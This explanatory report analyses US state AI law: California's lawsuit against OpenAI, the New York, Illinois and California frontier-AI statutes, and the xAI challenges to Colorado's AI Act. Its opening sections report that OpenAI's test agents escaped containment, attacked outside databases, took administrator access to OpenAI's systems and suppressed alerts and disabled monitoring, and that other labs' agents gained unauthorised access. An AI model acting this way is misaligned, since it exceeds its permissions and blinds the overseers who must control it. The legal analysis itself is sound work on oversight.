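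Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he was saying the state had been wrong to give up the broader SB 1047, which he believed would have covered the attack. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local. Wiener was running for Congress at the time. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate the problem.

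SB 1047 partly supports Wiener. It would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without being asked, even if no one was hurt. The state would still have had to connect the attack to a risk of mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. The bill's yearly outside audits might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. Its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models would have helped less, because OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped.

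### What the state alleges

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta mainly alleges that the attack was foreseeable. He argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

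The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information, and that they gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those cases may range from brief lapses to serious attacks, and the state will need details to show how dangerous they were.

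Bonta says OpenAI has refused to supply those details. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Suing gives him stronger tools, including court-ordered disclosure of documents and questioning of employees under oath. These could reveal more about OpenAI's testing than SB 53 has, although a judge may keep much of the evidence confidential.

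Some of the conduct Bonta describes may be closer to SB 53's definition of an incident than the July attack was. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents used deception to do this outside a test, and in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because incident reports are confidential.

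### Unfair competition

The complaint's caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and section 3494 of the Civil Code. It does not cite SB 53, so the state is not suing for SB 53's own penalties.

Section 17200, the core of California's unfair competition law, forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the state has to prove only one of the three. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and the attorney general doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure test environments while running experiments its safeguards could not contain. The case may depend on how specific those promises were, since courts rarely treat vague assurances of safety as deceptive.

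Courts use several tests for unfairness, and a common one weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI has a good argument on usefulness, because developers need to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks before they release it. The state can accept that argument and still object to how OpenAI did the testing.

A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law, so the case could include violations of SB 53. SB 53's rules against misleading statements and against breaking a published framework do not require an injury. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and broke its internal policies, conduct that resembles violations of both rules, though breaking an internal policy violates SB 53 only if the policy is part of the published framework.

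The unfair competition law also gives Bonta better remedies. SB 53 lets him seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but not a court order to change how a company tests its models. Under the unfair competition law he can seek such an order, as well as penalties of up to $2,500 per violation with no overall limit. The maximum total would be $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million Californians who had received a misleading statement.

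OpenAI could respond that the legislature considered frontier AI safety in 2025 and chose a limited set of duties in SB 53, which courts should not expand through a general law. This argument is difficult to make because SB 53's closing provisions state that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety, and it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must also show that OpenAI created or helped create the nuisance. Section 3494 lets public officials have a nuisance abated, meaning stopped or cleaned up.

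Lawyers have extended the old doctrine of public nuisance to modern products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 an Orange County judge rejected nuisance claims against several makers of opioid painkillers.

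When the state's lead paint case came to trial, the paint was still on people's walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in about two and a half days. Bonta therefore has to show a continuing danger. Courts can stop a threatened nuisance, but they generally want evidence that harm is likely, not just possible, which makes the 80 losses of control and the other attacks important to this claim. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release on the suit, the California Attorney General argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

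Bonta is asking the San Francisco Superior Court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose civil penalties. The most important remedy for safety would be an order governing how OpenAI contains and monitors models it is testing. A judge would then have to decide what adequate containment requires, which SB 53 leaves to developers.

### OpenAI's answer

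OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

OpenAI is right that the problem is not unique to it, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But those incidents make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The independent reports also do little to answer the allegation of poor oversight, because the METR investigators had agreed not to assess it.

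*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators, including METR, have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. If that is normal practice, OpenAI can argue that it met the industry's standard, and California can reply that the standard is too low.

### The 2025 agreement and the fifteen states

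Bonta also has leverage through the agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the attorney general supervises charities in California, so the company needed him not to oppose the change. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, the agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The committee can hold back a release it considers unsafe.

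That power might not have prevented the July attack, which happened during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. But the agreement gives Bonta grounds to question how OpenAI governs itself, and a breach could support a separate claim. Bonta is suing both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC.

Fifteen other states wrote to OpenAI on August 3. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) led the group, which included Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. All fifteen attorneys general were Republicans, even though a Republican White House was trying to restrict state regulation of AI. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, warned that courts could punish it for destroying evidence, and demanded that it protect whistleblowers.

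The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop running tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. This demand goes beyond anything SB 53 requires, and it carries a risk, since a developer that stopped testing would know less about what its models could do. The letter is a warning and cannot force OpenAI to comply, but the attorneys general said the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws that many of them enforce.

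### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI published its request for a stricter SB 53 on August 21, ten days before the legislative session ended. It wanted developers to watch for conduct that could both get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also asked for stronger security throughout development.

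That wording would cover the Hugging Face attack but not agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI is not a third party. It also might not cover a takeover of a public website that held no confidential information, which could matter for a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German site.

A year earlier, OpenAI had urged Newsom to prevent a patchwork of state rules and warned that early-stage companies could not absorb the costs. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, made a similar objection to the new request. He said extra monitoring could become a "moat" protecting large companies from smaller ones, but that the safeguards might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Lawmakers could largely avoid this problem by applying the new duties only to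 large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with its framework requirement.

The legislature did not adopt the request before it adjourned on August 31. The AI auditing bills it passed, SB 813 and AB 1405, left SB 53's list of reportable incidents unchanged. In October, lawmakers questioned AI executives at a committee hearing and called for "comprehensive" safeguards, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

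### What a federal override would do to the suit

No federal statute currently preempts the state's claims. If Congress overrode state AI laws, SB 53 would be an obvious target because it applies only to AI developers. Bonta's suit rests on generally applicable law, so whether it survived would probably depend on the federal statute's savings clause.

Airline deregulation shows why the wording matters. Congress barred state laws "relating to" airline rates, routes and services, but the same statute contained a general savings clause. When several states tried to use their ordinary consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, the Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that federal law preempted this use of those laws and that the general savings clause did not override the specific ban.

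A federal AI statute could avoid that result by expressly preserving generally applicable laws, even when states enforce them against AI developers. Bonta's claims about misleading statements would then be fairly safe from preemption. His nuisance claim would be more vulnerable, because he wants a court to control how a company tests AI models, and OpenAI could argue that such an order is AI regulation.

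The restructuring agreement might remain enforceable even if federal law preempted the lawsuit. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court rejected passengers' claims under a state consumer fraud law but let them sue for breach of contract, because the airline had made the contractual promises itself. OpenAI could face a similar argument about the safety commitments it made to Bonta, although a court might treat an agreement with a state official differently from a contract with passengers.

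The fifteen states that wrote to OpenAI would depend even more on the savings clause. None of them has a frontier law like SB 53, so general laws are their main way to hold the company accountable for an attack like the one in July.

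## The New York and Illinois frontier laws

New York and Illinois followed California in passing laws for frontier developers. New York's legislature passed a much stricter bill than California's SB 53, then replaced most of it with SB 53's text. Illinois used the same text and added a yearly outside audit. Neither law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Both use California's definition of a reportable incident, which California officials thought did not cover the attack.

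### The bill New York passed in June 2025

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which passed both houses on June 12, 2025. It applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models, whatever its revenue. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) went well beyond disclosure:

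- A developer could not release a model, or use it internally for anything but development and testing, if that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- Before deploying a model, the developer had to put appropriate safeguards against that risk in place.
- It had 72 hours to report incidents that showed an increased risk, such as stolen model weights or a critical failure of its controls, even if nobody was hurt.
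- It had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
- The act also covered smaller models trained by distillation, which means learning from a larger model or its outputs, if the computing power cost more than $5 million.
- The attorney general could seek a court order against a developer, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

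Early drafts also included outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Legislators had dropped both by the June vote.

### What the governor changed

New York governors can hold a bill for months and then sign it on the condition that the legislature passes a second bill revising it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that these "chapter amendments" range from technical fixes to changes that significantly weaken the bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with nearly verbatim text from SB 53. After ten days of bargaining,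 she signed the original bill on December 19 with an agreement to rewrite it.

She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after the December signing, so it seems to have been in force for about a week before the amendment postponed it to January 2027.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not bar developers from releasing dangerous models or require them to install safeguards. It also drops the distillation rule, the requirement to keep test records and the attorney general's power to seek court orders. The amendments cut maximum fines by 90 percent, and the theft of model weights now counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured.

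The amendments also reduced the duties of some developers. A start-up that spent $300 million training a frontier model and earned $40 million a year would have owed every duty in the June bill. Under the amended act, it owes only a basic transparency report and incident reports, and the act sets no fines for failing to deliver them.

The rewrite also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, which the June bill did not, and lowers the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, a requirement that frameworks explain "in detail" how developers handle risks, and a new state office for AI during the bargaining.

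That office is part of the Department of Financial Services and can write rules, including additional reporting requirements. It could arguably use this power to require reports of near misses like the July attack without waiting for the legislature.

### Who asked for the change

Hochul made the formal request. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The objection has some force, since the June bill never defined an unreasonable risk. But courts apply a reasonableness standard in every negligence case, and the bill's standard could have been clarified rather than removed.

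The technology industry had wanted a weaker bill for months. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the bill and against Bores, who was running for Congress. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Hochul raised campaign money with help from Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill. Bores, who supported the bill, co-hosted a fundraiser that brought Hochul nearly $250,000.

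Hochul's spokesperson told Issie Lapowsky of the AI news site Transformer (2025) that donations had no effect on the governor's decisions. One anonymous source in the article guessed that the political committee had "scared" Hochul, but a guess is weak evidence of motive. The same article reports that Tech:NYC, the local industry group, preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. If so, Hochul's opening proposal went further than the group had asked.

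### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The bill had sponsors from both parties, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) presented it as an accountability measure. The most prominent opponent of such laws was the federal government, which CSIS describes as actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

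A competing Illinois bill, state senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 contains no such protection and leaves existing rights to sue intact.

Most duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* come from the earlier California and New York laws. The whistleblower rules follow California's, while the 72-hour deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and the duty to register with the state follow New York's. The act also bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models.

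Under a new requirement that starts in January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and public reports. Those rules oblige developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor must examine whether a company did so, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework was good enough. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, an auditor with access to unredacted records could have established whether the company ever assigned them.

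The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience. CSIS worries that legal duties could drive independent researchers away from this work, although the Illinois act's fines apply only to developers.

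### The three laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | The same ten, "in detail" | California's wording |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
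| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office can fine for registration failures | Attorney general; the state emergency agency can fine for registration failures |
| Territorial reach | No clause | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | A similar clause, but only for registration |
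| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The three statutes do not conflict, because a developer can obey any one of them without breaking another. A developer can meet every deadline by reporting within 72 hours, and one detailed framework will satisfy all three states. Each law also lets developers redact published documents where another state's law requires it.

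The seven main differences in what developers must do concern the incident-reporting deadline, the agencies that receive reports, the detail in the framework, registration and its fees, whistleblower rules, the outside audit, and an Illinois requirement that risk summaries be machine-readable. Most of these add paperwork. Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need "only modest adjustments" apart from the audit.

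The nearest thing to a conflict comes from outside these laws, in the fifteen attorneys general's August letter demanding that OpenAI pause tests of its models' hacking skills. If OpenAI's framework commits it to those tests, pausing them could breach SB 53. The letter isn't binding, but a court order with the same terms would put the company in a difficult position.

Three states can also punish the same mistake. Once all the duties are in force, a developer that broke one promise in its framework could owe $1 million in each state, and a later violation could bring the total across the three states from $3 million to $7 million. These penalties are still small for a company with billions in revenue.

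### Why the laws converged

Much of the similarity comes from copying. The San Francisco Public Press found that the industry-friendly provisions added to New York's act were about a 95 percent match for California's text. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* calls New York's alignment a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states adopt California's rules. Governor Newsom encouraged this when he signed SB 53 by describing it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

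Copying SB 53 also spread its weaknesses. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above the threshold of 10^26 operations in May 2026, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. New York's distillation rule would have covered some models below the threshold. CSIS sees a reason for dropping the rule, since developers may find other ways to make small models powerful, but the amended act does not replace it.

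Companies wanted a single template because they build one model for the whole country. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after spending $200,000 on lobbying over it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". The industry's lobbying against stricter duties in both states explains why the common template was the lighter one better than this preference for uniformity does.

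Governors then had the final say, so Hochul could veto the RAISE Act if its sponsors refused her terms. Gounardes said of her office, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that." Copying a law that another Democratic governor had signed was also politically safer than imposing new limits on the industry.

### Frontier bills in other states

In an analysis that runs through June 2026, CSIS compared five state laws and bills with SB 1047 and with international and company frameworks. It found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with bills elsewhere moving towards California's version once the state had settled on one with few controversial duties.

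Massachusetts's bill, S. 2630, follows this pattern, with SB 53's thresholds and no audit requirement. Michigan's HB 4668 differs more. It would cover developers that spend over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on models in a year. It would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. Both bills were still pending in June, and CSIS thought Michigan's might lose its audit requirement as it advanced.

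### Learning from each other, or settling for less

The main evidence that states are learning from each other is the order in which they passed their laws. New York shortened the deadline in California's SB 53, raised the fines for repeat violations and created an office that can write rules. Illinois kept the shorter deadline and higher fines, restored the whistleblower protections that New York had left out, and required the outside audits that legislators in both earlier states had abandoned. If states were settling on the least demanding version, Illinois would have copied SB 53.

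The gaps in all three laws support the other reading. None sets a maximum level of risk, bars the release of a dangerous model, or requires reports of every serious near miss. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's ability to find security flaws. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and a less cautious company might have released the model. New York's original act would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop such a release.

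The June version of the RAISE Act might have required OpenAI to report the July attack as a critical failure of controls, although New York would have had to show that the models were developed, deployed or operating in the state. Illinois lawmakers finished their bill before the attack. California's legislature had time to respond but left SB 53's definition of an incident unchanged.

The record partly supports both readings. States have built on each other's methods for checking what developers disclose, but they have followed California in not limiting what developers may release. Lapowsky's source feared that Hochul's proposal would turn SB 53 from a floor into a "ceiling". So far SB 53 has acted as a ceiling for limits on release, but not for oversight, because Illinois also requires audits. The first audits are not due until 2028, however, and a draft bill in Congress would block state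 laws on AI development for three years, possibly before Illinois learns whether its audits work.

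## Colorado's AI Act and the xAI lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued Colorado, California and Minnesota over their AI laws. None of the suits concerns a law on frontier developers, but xAI's free speech arguments could also apply to California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. The Colorado suit had the largest effect. The Justice Department joined it, the state agreed not to enforce its law, and the legislature replaced the law before it came into force.

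### What Colorado required in 2024

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. The act was meant to stop AI from discriminating in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance and health care. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made such a decision or were a substantial factor in it. It set separate duties for developers, who build these systems, and deployers, who use them on people.

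The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, race or disability. The word "impact" meant that a system could violate the act by producing worse results for one group, even if nobody intended it. The definition excluded systems that companies used to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

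xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) is hostile to the act but cites its duties section by section. A developer had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. It also had to tell deployers how it had tested for bias, publish a summary of how it managed the risk, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of learning that its system had probably discriminated. Deployers had to adopt risk-management policies, assess each system's impact and tell people when they were using one.

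An employer in Denver that bought software to rank job applicants would have had to check the software for bias, tell applicants it was being used and give those it rejected a way to appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### Two years of delay

When Polis signed the bill, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation and objected that the act regulated results "regardless of intent". Within weeks Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise the act.

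In May 2025 Polis and Weiser asked the legislature to delay the act until January 2027, and a US senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, all Democrats, joined the request. In August Weiser called the act "really problematic," and legislators met in a special session. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could agree only to move the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. A working group that Polis had convened published a proposed rewrite on March 17, 2026 (Baker Botts, 2026), but no legislator had introduced it when xAI sued three weeks later.

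### The complaint and the free speech argument

xAI filed its suit in federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026, arguing that the act violated the First Amendment, the dormant Commerce Clause and the Equal Protection Clause and was too vague to enforce fairly.

The Commerce Clause claim was probably the weakest. xAI, a Nevada company with headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado, objected that the act applied wherever a system affected a Colorado resident. But xAI also said in its complaint that it did business in Colorado and had many registered users there. After the Supreme Court's pork decision, a law's effects on out-of-state producers are rarely enough to defeat it.

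The free speech claim was more ambitious. xAI argued that developers make editorial judgements when they build a language model, because they choose the training texts, write or select model answers, reward some answers over others, add standing instructions and filter the output. It gave the example of a developer from Oklahoma City who trains a model to name the local star, Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, as the best basketball player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had treated a social media company's choices about what to show in its main feeds as protected expression, and xAI wanted the same protection for developers' choices about how to shape a model.

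If Grok's answers are xAI's speech, a duty to prevent discriminatory answers regulates that speech. xAI argued that the act regulated it by content, because it covered answers about hiring but not about protein folding, and by viewpoint, because of the exemption for diversity. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. xAI said the act would fail because it covered unintended statistical imbalances, because it could apply even to a spreadsheet of applicants for a judge's clerkship, and because civil rights laws already forbid intentional discrimination.

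The case stopped before Colorado had to defend the act on the merits, but the state had a good reply. The act regulated decisions about people, and governments may regulate conduct even when it involves words. The Supreme Court said in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being treated as a regulation of speech. Likewise, a score that a bank uses to refuse a loan is part of the refusal. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination also covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so Colorado could argue that the act added little to what discrimination law already forbade.

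*Moody* doesn't settle the question for xAI either. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to an AI system. The editorial argument seems strong for Grok's answers to political questions, where xAI wants the model to take a particular approach, but it is much weaker for a ranking of job applicants, because the developer isn't trying to express anything with it.

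### The Justice Department and equal protection

The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, and the court agreed. According to the National Law Review, this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December 2025 executive order. The order had criticised Colorado's act by name and set up a task force to sue states, but it could not override state law, so the department needed a constitutional claim.

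The Justice Department based its complaint on equal protection. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department said the act required developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics" and distorted their models' output. A provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the department join private equal protection suits about race, sex or religion, which may explain why it relied on this claim.

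The argument depends on how a developer would avoid a disparate impact. Suppose that hiring software selects 30 of every 100 white applicants and 15 of every 100 Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is half the rate for white applicants, and federal guidelines generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The developer could fix this by lowering the passing score for Black applicants, but that would be a racial classification, and a state that required it would have to meet strict scrutiny. The department argues that a duty to avoid unequal results pushes developers towards adjustments like this. The act's exemption for diversity efforts helped the department, because it showed that the state had expressly allowed some kinds of unequal treatment but not others.

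Colorado could reply that developers had other ways to comply. In the same example, the software might weigh an applicant's postcode, which is a poor predictor of job performance but correlates with race. Dropping the postcode would narrow the gap without treating anyone differently because of race. Federal law has recognised disparate impact claims in employment since 1971, and in 2015 the Supreme Court upheld them in housing while warning against quotas. The exemption also permitted diversity efforts without requiring any.

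Colorado's position was still risky. The Supreme Court has grown more hostile to racial classifications, and Justice Scalia wrote in 2009 that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection. A ruling against Colorado on equal protection grounds could also have threatened much older disparate impact laws.

### The pause

No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. Colorado and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from opening an investigation or beginning enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to request that injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.

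The order is unusual because it covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session, although no such law existed yet. It is also unusual because its wording isn't limited to xAI, so one developer's suit stopped the state from enforcing the act against anyone.

### The replacement law

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, four days after the pause. Both houses had passed it by May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 act and the new one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination and focuses on telling people when software has affected a decision about them.

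| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one | Those whose output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor |
| General chatbots | Exempt only if they played no substantial part in such decisions | Exempt if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and the usage policy forbids it |
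| Developer's duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Bias tests, data governance and steps to reduce risk | Intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, limitations and instructions for human review |
| Developer's public statement on bias | Required | None |
| Developer's reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning of discrimination | None |
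| Deployer's bias controls | Risk-management policy and impact assessments | None, but records kept for three years |
| Notice to the person affected | Before the decision, with reasons after a bad outcome | Before the decision, with an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome |
| Correction and appeal | Correction of data, and human review if technically feasible | Correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
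| Penalties | Up to $20,000 per violation | Same maximum, but 60 days to fix most problems until 2030 |

The new act is more precise about human review. The reviewer must have the power to override the decision, be trained for the task, and examine the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the software's output. The act also keeps developers liable for discrimination under existing state law. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and a developer is liable only when the deployer used the system as the developer intended. Neither party can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told clients to check their AI contracts immediately because of this change.

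The new act makes larger concessions to particular industries. Insurers that comply with Colorado's existing rules on insurance algorithms automatically comply with this one. Hospitals in the state owe patients little more than a general notice that they use advanced technology, except when software decides who gets financial assistance. Lenders can usually rely on the notices federal law already requires. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the act, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee.

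The rewrite removed most of what xAI and the Justice Department had attacked, including the duty to prevent disparate impact, the exemption for diversity and the public statements on bias. The new act may not cover Grok. In its complaint, xAI argued that the 2024 act applied to it partly because recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up loan applications. Under the new act, xAI could probably avoid most duties by not promoting such uses and forbidding them in its usage policy. A court might then ask whether xAI still has a stake in the case.

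### Where the Colorado case stands

The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day the act takes effect. His office published an interim draft on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26. One disputed point is when the state should presume that software "materially influenced" a decision, which determines whether the act applies. The US Chamber of Commerce wants a narrower presumption. In its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber also asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

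The attorney general's office has told businesses that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. Crenshaw objects that such a promise doesn't bind anyone, but the April order is binding. If the state adopted its rules on January 1, xAI would have until January 29 to seek an injunction. If the judge, Daniel Domenico, then ruled on April 1, the attorney general could act only on violations after April 15. Companies will have to meet the new duties from January, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reminded them in November, but the state can't punish them for early failures.

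### Why Colorado retreated

The lawsuit came too late to be the main cause of the act's revision. Colorado's leaders had promised changes 22 months before xAI sued, and the governor's working group had already published its draft. Some of the final text also predates the suit. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes language that Polis released in March, under which developers would be responsible for discrimination when deployers used their systems as designed. The 2026 act contains much the same rule.

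The effect of federal pressure on the resulting law is also hard to identify. The legislature removed the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the executive order of December 2025 had attacked, but Polis had raised a similar objection in 2024. A legislature trying mainly to satisfy Washington could have repealed the act without replacing it. Colorado instead kept developers' liability, added new consumer rights and continued making rules.

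Business opposition and the governor's doubts explain more, though the two are hard to separate because Polis and his allies warned, as the industry did, that the act could drive companies out of Colorado. Their complaints had persuaded legislators to delay the act but not to agree on a new one. Legislators probably reached agreement because the act was due to take effect on June 30 and their session was due to end in mid-May. The lawsuit may have helped by adding the prospect of an expensive defence of an act that the state's own attorney general had criticised, and the Justice Department's entry into the case added to the pressure. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) describes broad support from both parties for the replacement after two years of work.

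Colorado's retreat was also part of the wider collapse of protections against algorithmic discrimination, which reached states that no one had sued.

### California's training data law

xAI had already sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of the data they used for training. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists what they must describe, including the sources of the data, when the company collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI said the law compelled it to speak and would expose trade secrets about how it trains its models.

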